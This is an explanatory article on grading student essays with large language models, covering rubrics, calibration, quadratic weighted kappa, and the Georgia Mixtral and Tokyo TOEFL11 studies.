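# Grading essays with large language models: with a rubric, without one, and with structured output

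## What a language model has to be told before it can mark an essay

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to predict the mark that a human reader would give a piece of student writing. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, trace the field from early systems that relied on word frequencies and hand-crafted features to neural networks that learn from large sets of marked essays. Systems of both kinds need those marked essays before they can mark anything. A large language model (LLM), the kind of general text generator behind ChatGPT, does not. A teacher can paste in an essay, ask for a mark and get one in seconds. How well that mark agrees with a human one depends partly on the prompt, which is the set of instructions that the model receives with the essay. (Papers on essay scoring also use "prompt" for the task set for students;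 "essay question" is the clearer name for that.)

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) prints extracts from an essay by a sixth-grade student in the United States. The student had read "A Cowboy Who Rode the Waves", a text about a programme whose volunteers crossed the ocean to help people after World War II, and was asked to write as Luke, one of the volunteers, and persuade others to join. The student begins "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys", writes the name of the war as "World War 11", gives several reasons, backs one of them with a line from the text, and ends with "an oppurtunity of a lifetime". The human mark was 4 out of 6.

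A teacher could send this essay to a model with one line: mark this essay from 1 to 6. The teacher could also send the same request with a rubric and a required answer format. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, wrote a prompt of this fuller kind for essays from the same collection. It gives the model the role of an expert essay rater and restricts it to the rubric provided. The official six-level rubric follows, then the essay. The answer must have a field for the score, which can only be a whole number from 1 to 6, and a field for a one-sentence rationale. In shortened form, the rubric looks like this:

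| Mark | Mastery | Point of view and evidence | Organisation and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Clear and consistent | Insightful position, clearly appropriate evidence | Smooth progression, varied and accurate language, very few errors |
| 5 | Reasonably consistent | Effective position, mostly appropriate evidence | Well organised and focused, few errors |
| 4 | Adequate, perhaps with lapses | A position with adequate evidence | Organised for the most part, some errors |
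| 3 | Developing | Evidence may fall short | Limited focus, gaps in coherence, errors that add up |
| 2 | Little | Vague position, too little evidence | Poor organisation, frequent errors |
| 1 | Very little or none | Perhaps no workable position | Disorganised, with errors that obscure the meaning |

The one-line request leaves the model to supply everything in that table. It does not specify which qualities count. The cowboy essay has a clear position and bad spelling, and a reader could reasonably care about either. The request also does not specify how much each quality counts or what each mark means, so a 4 might mean "adequate", "better than most sixth-graders" or "two faults found". Because the request does not set a format for the result, the model may answer with "4/6", "a strong 4, perhaps a 5" or three paragraphs of advice with a number somewhere inside. The cases that follow test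 these gaps one by one.

Even the longer prompt mostly leaves open how much weight each quality should get. The rubric names the qualities and describes the marks, and the answer format sets how the model reports them. But each level of the rubric mixes argument, evidence, organisation and errors, so an essay fits one level neatly only if its qualities are all at about the same level. The cowboy essay does not fit neatly. When Hong and colleagues had a model mark its qualities separately, it got 4 for the position, 4 for the evidence, 3 for organisation and 3 for language. The plain average is 3.5, halfway between two marks.

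A prompt can tell the model how to mark an essay that doesn't show every feature of a level. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) does this for a sixth-grade narrative task marked from 0 to 4, by having the model choose the level whose description fits best as a whole. The same prompt tells the model to reward a longer essay only if the extra text supplies more of what the rubric describes, and to judge errors by sixth-grade expectations. A human marker would probably learn all of this in training, and few rubrics spell it out.

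### Rubrics, example essays and calibration

Zero-shot grading means asking a model for a mark when it has had no training on the task and sees no marked example essays. The prompt may still include a rubric. Rangel and Davalos describe their scoring as zero-shot although every request contains the complete official rubric, and many other papers use the term in the same way. A zero-shot result is therefore evidence about grading without criteria only if the prompt contained none.

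Unconstrained grading is zero-shot grading with no rubric. The one-line request is an example, even if the teacher adds "you are an experienced English teacher", because a role and a mark range do not describe a good essay. Some prompts fall between unconstrained grading and grading with a full rubric. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a review of work that uses language models as evaluators, describes stating a range and the main criteria as the simplest method of scoring. Its example prompt asks for a rating of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail on a scale of 1 to 10. This names the qualities to judge but does not explain the difference between a 6 and a 7. A full rubric states in writing both what is judged and what each mark means.

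Rubrics come in two main types. A holistic rubric, like the one in the table above, describes each level and gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric gives separate marks for criteria such as organisation and grammar, then combines them. The separate marks show differences that a single overall mark would hide. In an example from *ICLE++* (2026), an essay about the prison system earns 4 for keeping to the question and 4 for a clear thesis. It gets 3.5 each for technical quality, sentence structure and cohesion, 3 for organisation because the thesis comes too late, and 2.5 for development because some ideas lack examples.

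Combining the criteria into one mark raises the question of weights again, but now the weights are explicit. In DREsS, a collection of essays by learners of English that Hong and colleagues also used, the overall mark is the sum of separate ratings for content, organisation and language, and runs from 3 to 15. This sum counts each criterion equally, but a school that cares more about content can give it more weight.

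Example essays are marked essays included in the prompt with the essay to be marked. A prompt that contains them is no longer zero-shot. A teacher might include one cowboy essay that human readers marked 2 and another that they marked 5, so that the model has an example of each of those marks as well as a description.

An output schema is a machine-readable definition of the fields, types and allowed values in an answer, usually written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Rangel and Davalos's schema has the two fields already described, and a reply of "4.5" or "B+" would break it. Software can enforce part of a schema through constrained decoding, which blocks text that would break the schema as the model generates its answer. The schema controls only the form of the mark, so a valid mark can still be wrong.

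Calibration uses a small set of human-marked essays to map a model's marks onto the human scale. For example, if human readers gave a 5 to most of the essays in that set that the model marked 4, calibration changes the model's later 4s to 5s. This doesn't change the model or its prompt, so researchers can calibrate a zero-shot grader, although the system as a whole then relies on human marks.

Calibration is different from fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on marked essays. Calibration needs far fewer marked essays. Ormerod and Kehat fine-tuned their models on 17,307, while Hong and colleagues calibrated theirs on 200.

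### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how closely a model's marks match human marks. The human marks are a reference rather than the truth, since two careful readers often give the same essay different marks. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays that the model and the human gave the same mark. Adjacent agreement is the share where their marks are within one point of each other.

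Adjacent agreement, the share of essays marked within one point of the human mark, can be close to meaningless on real data. Rangel and Davalos drew a random sample of 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of American school essays marked from 1 to 6. Human markers gave 79 essays a 1, 267 a 2, 372 a 3, 210 a 4, 62 a 5 and 10 a 6. A program that ignored the text and gave every essay a 3 would reach 37% exact agreement and 85% adjacent agreement on this sample.

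Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement one would expect by chance, and it penalises large differences most. For a scale with K marks, the standard definition is

QWK = 1 − [sum of w(i,j) × O(i,j)] / [sum of w(i,j) × E(i,j)], with w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here O(i,j) is the number of essays that the human marked i and the model marked j. E(i,j) is the number expected in that cell if the two sets of marks were unrelated but each rater's totals for each mark stayed the same. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between the two marks, so a difference of two marks counts four times as much as a difference of one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

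Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that the tables are unnecessary. The upper sum is just the sum of squared differences between the two sets of marks, and the lower one also reduces to simple totals. Dividing both by the number of essays gives an equivalent form that is much easier to read:

QWK = 1 − mean squared difference / (variance of human marks + variance of model marks + squared difference of the means)

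The denominator is the average squared gap between human and model marks when they are paired at random. For the program that gives every essay a 3, the numerator equals the denominator, so its QWK is 0.

Now take six essays with the human marks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and two models.

| | Marks | Exact agreement | Adjacent agreement | Average bias | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | | | | |
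| Model A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | +0.83 | 0.857 |
| Model B | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 0.474 |

Model A is one mark too high on five essays and right on the last, so the mean squared difference is 5/6, or 0.833. The human marks have a variance of 2.917 and Model A's have a variance of 2.222. The means differ by 0.833, which squares to 0.694. The denominator is 2.917 + 2.222 + 0.694 = 5.833, so QWK is 1 − 0.833/5.833 = 0.857. Model B's squared differences are 4, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4, with a mean of 1.667. Its marks hardly vary, with a variance of 0.25, and their mean equals the human mean. The denominator is 2.917 + 0.25 + 0 = 3.167, so QWK is 1 − 1.667/3.167 = 0.474.

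Which model is better depends on the measure. Model B has twice as many exact matches and no average bias, so it looks better on those two figures alone. But it gives the weakest writer a 3 and the strongest a 4. This is called score compression, where too many marks fall in the middle, so weak essays score too high and strong ones too low. The average bias doesn't show this because the errors at the two ends cancel out. Rangel and Davalos found score compression in all 18 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that they tested on the full sample.

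Model A's high QWK is misleading for a different reason. The model puts the essays in nearly the right order but marks almost all of them too generously. In a school with a pass mark of 4, a student whom human readers gave a 3 would pass.

The two faults also need different repairs. Subtracting one mark from everything Model A gives raises its QWK from 0.857 to 0.968. Subtraction can only hurt Model B, which has no bias to remove. Calibration that turned Model B's 3s into 2s and its 4s into 5s would raise its QWK to 0.871, but the model would still give the same mark to essays that human readers marked 1, 2 and 3, because no mapping can recover a distinction missing from the original marks. Rangel and Davalos likewise warn that a model that shifts every mark and one that squeezes them together can have similar QWK, and that subtracting a constant corrects only the shift.

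QWK also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, because its squared penalty treats the step from 1 to 2 the same as the step from 4 to 5. Vaughn and Justice note that some critics reject this assumption for human ratings. The official ASAP 2.0 rubric instructs raters to treat the steps as equal, but they may not manage to do so. For all these reasons, it is sensible to report several measures together. Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the scoring of the state's school tests, lists both exact agreement and QWK among its evaluation metrics.

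### ASAP 2.0, TOEFL11 and the 0.70 threshold

ASAP 2.0 is one of two essay collections that supply many of the figures in this field. It is named after the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a competition for scoring software. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) describes it as about 25,000 argumentative essays by US secondary students, each written in response to a source text. Ormerod and Kehat report 17,307 training essays and 7,421 test essays from grades 6, 8, 9 and 10, with an average length of about 376 words in the training set and 343 in the test set. Topics in the training set include driverless cars, the Electoral College and the Seagoing Cowboys.

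The collection replaces an older one, also called ASAP, which has 12,978 essays on eight questions. Researchers marked some of those essays by criterion and others with a simple holistic rubric, which made results hard to compare across questions. Crossley and colleagues used consistent rubrics for the new collection and added the source texts and demographic data about the students.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) describes TOEFL11 as a set of 12,100 argumentative essays written by English learners in 2006 and 2007 for the TOEFL iBT, an English proficiency test. The essays answer eight different questions, and there are 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. The original marks ran in half points from 1 to 5, but the public version groups them into three bands, low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4.0 to 5.0).

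With three bands, chance agreement is a serious problem. The medium band holds 54.3% of the essays, the high band 34.7% and the low band 11.0%, so a program that always answered "medium" would be exactly right more than half the time and never more than one band out. The mix also differs by first language, with 61.2% of essays by German speakers in the high band, against 17.1% of those by Japanese speakers. As Gayed points out, if a model is more accurate in one band than in another, its accuracy will differ between language groups even if it treats equally good essays alike.

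The usual minimum for QWK is 0.70. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), a study from the testing organisation ETS, traces this figure to a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. The reasoning is that at a correlation of 0.70, the automated marks account for about half the variance in the human ones, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. The threshold is a convention, and Liu, Brew and colleagues call the choice of such thresholds "rather arbitrary" in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (2014). They took 0.70 as the minimum for high-stakes tests and used more lenient labels for their own low-stakes items, with 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as good.

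The 2012 framework had two other rules, which later papers mention less often. Agreement between the model and a human should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans, and the model's average mark should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. In the example, Model A easily passes the 0.70 test but fails the rule on average marks, because its marks are about half a standard deviation too high. Model B passes the rule on average marks but fails on QWK.

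Automated marks can pass both checks and still do poorly at predicting the "true score", the average mark that a response would get from many human raters. Casabianca and colleagues report a test item with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages. On their measure of how well the automated marks predicted the true score, which has a maximum of 1, the item reached 0.25.

Ormerod and Kehat report a QWK of 0.745 between two human raters on ASAP 2.0. All six models they fine-tuned beat that figure, with values from 0.784 to 0.798, so it is not the ceiling that many papers take it to be. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, explains that human marks contain error, so a comparison of two human raters has error on both sides, whereas a model that predicted the true score perfectly would face error on only one. The human–human figure can therefore underestimate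 the best attainable QWK. A model that reaches 0.745 on ASAP 2.0 agrees with a human rater about as well as a second human would, which is a fair target for a system that replaces one of two raters.

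## The Georgia study of science answers: 33.5% without a rubric, about 50% with one

The most widely quoted figures for marking without a rubric come from short science answers by middle-school students, not essays. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (2024), Wu, Saraf and colleagues at the University of Georgia compared a language model's marks for such answers with human marks. The model gave exactly the same mark as the human on 33.5% of the answers when it had no rubric and on about 50% when it had one. The team posted the paper in July 2024 and revised it in February 2025, and *Technology, Knowledge and Learning* published it in 2025.

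A University of Georgia press release publicized the figures in May 2025 and attributed them to "LLMs" in general. The local radio report, WUGA's *UGA study finds AI can help teachers grade faster* (2025), said that the AI had generated its own rubric, then gave the 33.5% figure. Wilkins's article for the technology site Futurism, *Teachers Using AI to Grade Their Students’ Work Sends a Clear Message*, called the texts homework and presented 33.5% as the result of letting the model create its own grading system.

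The study tested only one model, Mixtral-8x7B-instruct, on answers to assessment questions. Wu and colleagues chose this open-weight model with 47 billion parameters because it was free and had beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo in human evaluations, so the result reflects the models of 2023 and early 2024. Mixtral matched the human mark on 33.5% of the answers when it had no analytic rubric, and on 48% to 55% when it used rubrics it had written itself.

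### The answers and the human marks

The questions belong to seven assessment tasks, mostly about physics. One task asks students to develop a particle model that predicts how a substance's temperature changes when thermal energy moves to or from it. Two of the tasks have two levels of achievement and five have three, such as Beginning, Developing and Proficient. Wu and colleagues left out the questions that ask for a drawing, leaving 12 items with written answers. For each item they randomly sampled 100 human-marked answers, balanced across the levels, so Mixtral marked 1,200 answers in each condition.

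Xiaoming Zhai, the corresponding author, had worked on questions of this kind in a 2022 paper with He and Krajcik. In one question, students watch a video of red dye spreading in water at three temperatures, draw a model of what happens and describe the model in writing. The description reaches the upper of two levels if it states that the water and dye particles move faster when the water is hotter. One student wrote that the model showed how fast the colour came off an M&M "in different water temperatures". This answer mentions speed, water and temperature but not particles, and the human markers put it at the lower level.

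Human markers could apply such rubrics consistently. Zhai's markers worked in pairs and trained until they reached a weighted kappa of 0.75 (QWK is one form of weighted kappa), and later checks gave values from 0.77 to 1.00. Software trained on several hundred marked answers per question agreed with the human marks on 86% to 94% of the written answers. These percentages look better than they are because most answers to most questions fell into a single level (82% on one question). But the software still reached 86% agreement on the question with the most even spread (39%, 36% and 25% across three levels). A weak result from Mixtral therefore can't be explained by questions that nobody could mark reliably.

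### The six conditions

The scoring prompt told Mixtral to act as an impartial middle school science educator and to follow the analytic rubric strictly. In this study, an analytic rubric is a short list of rules, each naming something the answer has to express, and an answer that satisfies more rules generally earns a higher level. Wu and colleagues did not ask for step-by-step reasoning or include marked answers in the scoring prompt, because they wanted the result to depend mainly on the rubric. Mixtral always output its most probable next word, which removes random variation between runs.

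| Analytic rubric given to Mixtral for scoring | Exact agreement | Standard deviation across the 12 items | Answers matched, of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.83% | 11.50 | 418 |
| Written by humans | 50.41% | 12.18 | 605 |
| Written by Mixtral after one example rubric | 49.17% | 13.28 | 590 |
| Written by Mixtral after 11 example rubrics | 49.41% | 10.19 | 593 |
| Written by Mixtral after 11 example rubrics and the item's holistic rubric | 54.58% | 9.01 | 655 |
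| Written by Mixtral after 11 example rubrics and some marked answers | 48.41% | 10.17 | 581 |

The last column follows from the percentages. The first two rows differ slightly from the figures in the press because the paper gives 33.5% and 50.2% in its text but 34.83% and 50.41% in its results table. The paper doesn't explain the differences, which come to 16 answers and three answers, too few to affect any conclusion.

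Mixtral's agreement with human markers varied widely from one question to the next, with standard deviations of about 12 points, so a teacher grading a single question could see much higher or lower agreement than the average.

### Comparison with guessing

A random guess is right one time in three on a three-level item and one time in two on a two-level item. Since the levels were balanced, a program that gave every answer the same level would do equally well. The average for the whole set depends on how many of the 12 items have two levels:

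chance agreement = (50% × a + 33.3% × (12 − a)) / 12, where a is the number of two-level items

Two of the seven tasks have two levels, but the paper doesn't report how many items came from them. If each supplied one item, chance agreement is 36.1%, and every further two-level item adds about 1.4 points. Mixtral's 34.83% without an analytic rubric is below 36.1%, so it did no better than guessing. Even if every item had three levels, Mixtral would be only 1.5 points above chance, about the size of the sampling error for 1,200 answers.

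If guessing scores 36.1%, Mixtral's score of about 50% with the human rubric is about 22% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. The best of its own rubrics took it about 29% of the way. Wilkins likened the 50% to a car with an even chance of failing on the highway. The comparison is loose, because a wrong mark on a three-level item can be off by one level or two, and the paper reports only whether the mark was exactly right. Without the distribution of errors, readers can't calculate QWK or tell whether Mixtral was too generous, too harsh or kept giving the same mark.

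Wu and colleagues do not make clear what Mixtral's prompt contained in the unguided condition. Every item came with a human-written holistic rubric as well as an analytic one, and the condition is labeled only "no analytic rubric", so the prompt may still have included the holistic rubric. If it did, Mixtral had a description of each level and still graded at chance, and the familiar phrase "without a rubric" is wrong. Otherwise, this was unconstrained grading, in which a word like "Developing" has no stated meaning. The paper also doesn't explain what happened to the instruction to follow "the Analytic Rubric provided previously" when there was no such rubric. If it stayed in the prompt, the reference to a missing document could have lowered the result by itself.

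### How Mixtral wrote its own rubrics

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model would use the same criteria as a human marker. They asked Mixtral to write an analytic rubric for each item, with the smallest set of rules that together covered the whole task. The one-shot prompt included the human analytic rubric for one other item, and the full-shot prompt included those for all 11 other items. A third version added the human holistic rubric for the item to the full-shot prompt, and a fourth instead added up to five student answers to the item with their human marks.

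To compare the results with the human rubrics, the researchers used a second, smaller language model, a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning from 0 to 1. Two rules counted as a match at 0.6 or above. Precision is the share of Mixtral's rules that match a human rule, and recall is the share of human rules that match one of Mixtral's. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

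Suppose the human rubric has two rules and Mixtral writes three. Two of Mixtral's rules match the same human rule, and none matches the other. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. A model loses precision if it writes many rules to cover more possibilities, and loses recall if it writes only one rule that is likely to match.

| What Mixtral saw before writing | Rules per rubric | Precision | Recall | F1 |
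|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example rubric | 3.25 | 0.525 | 0.701 | 0.580 |
| 11 example rubrics | 2.50 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.664 |
| 11 example rubrics and the holistic rubric | 2.75 | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.752 |
| 11 example rubrics and marked answers | 3.33 | 0.326 | 0.528 | 0.350 |

(These are averages over the 12 items, so the F1 column does not follow exactly from the precision and recall columns. The human rubrics had 2.25 rules on average.)

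Adding the holistic rubric raised F1 from 0.664 to 0.752, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding marked answers lowered F1 to 0.350, a statistically significant drop.

Some of the mismatches are about wording more than science. For a question about a ball in hot and cold air, the human rule was that air particles inside the ball move faster when thermal energy reaches it. Given one example rubric, Mixtral wrote that the air molecules move slower at the lower temperature and take up less space, so the ball looks less inflated. This describes the same physics from the cold side, but the rule counted as wrong. Wu and colleagues defend the strictness because a student who can describe the cold ball may not know what happens in the hot one. That is reasonable for a test of what students understand, but it means F1 measures closeness to a particular human rubric, and rules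 that a science teacher would accept can score low.

### Keywords in place of reasoning

The rubrics that Mixtral wrote after seeing marked answers had a more serious fault. One item asks students to explain how their model shows that transferring thermal energy to water changes the movement of the water molecules and the temperature. Mixtral wrote suitable rules for this item when it had one example rubric and when it had 11. When it also had marked answers, it wrote a rule that the student's model shows the "kinetic energy of the water molecules before and after heating", and a similar rule about the molecules themselves. Neither rule requires the student to state that heating makes the molecules move faster, so an answer that names kinetic energy and heating would satisfy both, even if the student believed that molecules slow down when water gets hot.

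The researchers sorted the faulty rules by hand for the nine items on which Mixtral's best setting had produced no wrong rules. The most common fault was a missing chain of reasoning when the prompt included marked answers, and inappropriate wording, as in the ball example, when it included a single example rubric.

Marked answers may lead a model to rely on keywords because they show which answers scored well without showing why. Good answers to the water question contain words such as "kinetic energy" more often than poor ones, so a list of those words separates the examples well enough. Wu and colleagues concede that a student who uses the words has probably described the process correctly. They call such rules shortcuts because students could learn to supply the words alone, and the marks would then lose their meaning. This problem would not show up in an agreement figure from students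 who didn't know how the grader worked.

In the press release, Zhai described a related fault, "over-inferring". If a student mentions a rise in temperature, the model assumes the student knows that the particles speed up, although a human marker could not tell that from the text. The paper has less evidence for this than the coverage implies. Its analysis of shortcuts covers the rules that Mixtral wrote, mainly after seeing marked answers. The researchers did not check individual marks to see how often Mixtral credited an idea the student never expressed.

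### Does a better rubric lead to better marks?

Wu and colleagues argue that the closer a rubric is to the human one, the more accurate the marks. Their evidence is a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94 between F1 and exact agreement. This statistic compares two orderings and ignores the size of the gaps. The six conditions fall in the same order on both measures, except that the human rubric comes first on F1 and second on agreement, while the rubric that drew on the holistic one comes second and first. With n = 6 and squared rank differences that add up to 2, the formula gives

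1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35) = 0.943

The rank correlation between F1 and agreement rests on only six points, and two of their F1 values were not measured. The human rubric has an F1 of 1 because it is compared with itself, and the condition with no analytic rubric has an F1 of 0 because there was nothing to compare. Three of the four rubrics that Mixtral wrote are within one percentage point of each other in agreement, from 48.41% to 49.41%, although their F1 ranges from 0.350 to 0.664. Going from one example rubric to 11 adds three matches in 1,200 answers, but it counts as much in the rank correlation as going from no rubric to the keyword rubrics, which adds 163.

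The sizes of the gaps suggest instead that nearly all the gain comes from having some analytic rubric. The human rubric raised agreement by 15.6 points. The rubrics with the lowest F1, in which about two thirds of the rules matched nothing a human had written, raised it by 13.6 points. Even a poor list of rules mentions the relevant subject matter, and it may give the model a way to sort answers into levels by the number of rules they satisfy. Keywords are also correlated with good answers, as the researchers point out. A rubric can therefore improve agreement substantially while leaving out the reasoning that the question is meant to test.

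Mixtral's best rubrics beat the human rubric by 4.2 points, or 50 answers, so likeness to the human rubric can't be all that mattered. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model follows instructions better when they are in its own style, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation may be that Mixtral's rubrics carried over information from the holistic rubric, which it had read before writing them, that the human analytic rubric lacked. Either way, the result isn't evidence that a model can do without human criteria, because Mixtral had a human description of the levels and 11 human rubrics to imitate.

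### Later work on model-written rubrics and short answers

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tried marked examples again, with newer models and with essays, in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*. Their method starts from a rubric, which can be as short as an instruction to rate the response from 1 to 6 on its content. The model marks ten essays and gives its reasons, then receives the human marks and rewrites the rubric to reduce the differences. The program tests the new version on 100 other marked essays and keeps it only if QWK goes up. After ten rounds on one question from the older ASAP collection, a rubric that started as the one-line instruction reached a QWK of 0.48. Without refinement, the detailed human rubric reached 0.26 and the one-line instruction 0.17.

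Mixtral saw at most five marked answers and wrote its rules in one attempt, and nothing checked whether they worked. Harada and colleagues showed the model its own mistakes and discarded revisions that did not help, which probably explains much of the difference. Refinement helped four of the five models on the ASAP question but only two of the five on TOEFL11, where a bare scale already did about as well as a detailed rubric. The method also selects for QWK alone, so it would keep a keyword rule that happened to agree with human marks. Wu and colleagues' objection to shortcuts therefore still applies, and 0.48 is well short of the usual 0.70.

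Short answers remained difficult for prompted models after Mixtral. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies that used language models to mark children's short answers to ten questions. The best results from prompting alone, with GPT-4 or GPT-4.1, were far worse than those of scoring software from 2012. A question's difficulty for human markers had no detectable effect on the models' performance, and some of the easiest questions for humans to mark were the hardest for the models. This fits the Georgia items, where pairs of human markers agreed closely and Mixtral struggled. Hardy also cites work in which adding marked examples to the prompt did not improve GPT models' marking and often made it worse.

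Newer models with fuller instructions have done better on science. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic to mark student work from the Massachusetts state tests, and found substantial agreement with human markers in science and mathematics, especially from the larger models. Some of the researchers work for Colleague AI, a company that sells grading software. Good science results don't carry over to every kind of writing. The same models were less consistent in English, and the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that leading models of April 2026 matched the human degree class on only about half of psychology essays.

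Tian and colleagues always gave the models the question, the official rubric and sample answers at different marks, so their results do not show how the same models would mark science answers without a rubric. They cite an earlier experiment in which the question, the rubric and an instruction to reason step by step together raised GPT-4's accuracy on science answers by about 13 percentage points, close to the gain Mixtral got from its weakest rubrics.

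## The Tokyo study of TOEFL essays: full rubric, short rubric, no rubric

The Georgia figures, 33.5% exact agreement without a rubric and about 50% with one, come from a single model marking short science answers, and it is unclear what input that model had without a rubric. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring using Large Language Models?* (Yoshida, 2025), a University of Tokyo paper from May 2025, reports a cleaner test on essays. Yoshida had four models mark all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, a collection of writing by learners of English, and changed only the marking criteria between runs. The conference on Artificial Intelligence in Education accepted the paper that year.

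The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic), GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta). All four date from 2024, and the first three are small, cheap versions of their makers' models, so the results do not show how well even that year's best models grade essays.

### Three versions of the prompt

The full-rubric prompt contained the official 375-word TOEFL rubric. For the short-rubric prompt, Yoshida cut this to 78 words, with one line for each level from 0 to 5. An essay at level 3, for example, covers the topic "but lacks depth or clarity", with limited variety of language and occasional errors. In the no-rubric prompt, a single sentence replaced the rubric: "Rate the response on a scale of 0 to 5."

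The no-rubric prompt still included the essay question and a format for the answer, and it told the model to act as a rater on a high-stakes English exam for second-language learners. A model trained on text about such exams can infer that grammar and vocabulary count and that the writers are not native speakers. *Evaluating large language models for criterion-based grading from agreement to consistency* (2024) used IELTS, another English test, partly because language models should have seen plenty of text about it in training, and the same is probably true of TOEFL. Yoshida's experiment therefore measures what a written rubric adds to a prompt that already describes the marking task well, in much more detail than a teacher gives by pasting in an essay and typing "grade this".

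The paper prints one template for all three conditions. It instructs the model to base its rating on "the rubric below" and mentions sample ratings by experts, although none of the conditions includes sample ratings. If Yoshida left this wording in the no-rubric prompt, the model was told to follow a rubric but given only a scale. The Georgia prompt may have had the same flaw.

### From six marks to three bands

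The public version of TOEFL11 gives only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Yoshida converted the models' marks to match. A mark above 3 became high, 3 became medium and anything below 3 became low. Yoshida then coded high, medium and low as 3, 2 and 1 and calculated QWK.

This conversion is coarse. The largest band, medium, covers human marks of 2.5, 3 and 3.5, but a model that keeps to the rubric's whole-number levels can place an essay there only by giving it a 3. A human 3.5 and a model 4 differ by half a point but count as a full band apart, while a human 4 and a model 5 count as perfect agreement. QWK in this study therefore depends heavily on how a model separates 3s from 4s, and a model that marks slightly high moves many essays out of the largest band.

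Yoshida used the bootstrap to test which differences in QWK were more than chance. This method draws essays at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates QWK on each new sample. The middle 95% of the values from 1,000 samples form a confidence interval. To compare two prompts, Yoshida used a paired bootstrap, which evaluates both on the same samples so that a draw of easy essays cannot favour one of them. Holm's correction then set a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

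### Results: a rubric helped three models and hurt one

Claude, GPT and Llama agreed with the human bands significantly better with a rubric than without one. The full rubric improved agreement by less than 0.01 over the short one for Claude and Llama, and made no significant difference for GPT. With 12,100 essays, a bootstrap test can detect differences far too small to matter in a classroom, so Yoshida rightly treats the two rubrics as equivalent for these models.

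Yoshida shows the QWK for each model and prompt in a chart and puts it at around 0.6 in the text. For the three models that gained from having a rubric, Yoshida reports in the text that the gain was significant but not how large it was. Even a small difference can be significant in this study, so the omission matters. The paper is better evidence that a short rubric can replace a long one than that a rubric makes a large difference.

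By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Flash's QWK fell significantly as the rubric grew, and its marks rose, moving away from the human bands. Yoshida points to earlier findings that long prompts can weaken a model's reasoning or its adherence to instructions. That could explain why Gemini's marks became less accurate, but not why they rose. The longer descriptions may also have led Gemini to put the line between a 3 and a 4 lower than the human raters did, which would greatly reduce agreement once the marks were converted to bands. If so, calibrating it on a small set of human-marked essays might recover much of the lost agreement.

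The short rubric also makes the prompt shorter. Models read text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token. For GPT-4o-mini, the average prompt, including the essay, was 502 tokens with no rubric, 619 with the short rubric and 993 with the full one. Yoshida also presents the short rubric as less work, since detailed rubrics take time and expertise to write. But the short rubric here was a summary of one that testing experts had already written. It remains untested whether a 78-word rubric by a busy teacher would do as well.

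Yoshida concludes that none of the four models is ready for practical use with prompting alone, because agreement between experts is typically around 0.8 to 0.9. That range comes from a 2023 paper on other, shorter essays, so the comparison is loose, but 0.6 is also below the usual threshold of 0.70.

Studies of later models have not clearly settled the matter. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues refined rubrics automatically, and even when they started from a simple rubric, the refined version did about as well as a detailed human-written one, or better. Refinement added up to 0.47 to QWK on the older ASAP essays but at most 0.19 on TOEFL11, so the wording of the criteria seems to matter less for TOEFL essays than for American school essays. In *Are the Reasoning Models Good at Automated Essay Scoring?*, Yoshida (2025) found that giving marked example essays to reasoning models, which work through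 a problem before they answer, significantly improved their marking. Telling them to reason step by step had less effect.

### Keywords or full descriptions

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, ran a similar comparison on three collections of essays: 24,728 from ASAP 2.0, each with one overall mark; 8,487 from DREsS, marked on three criteria; and 6,482 from ELLIPSE, written by English learners and marked on six. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family.

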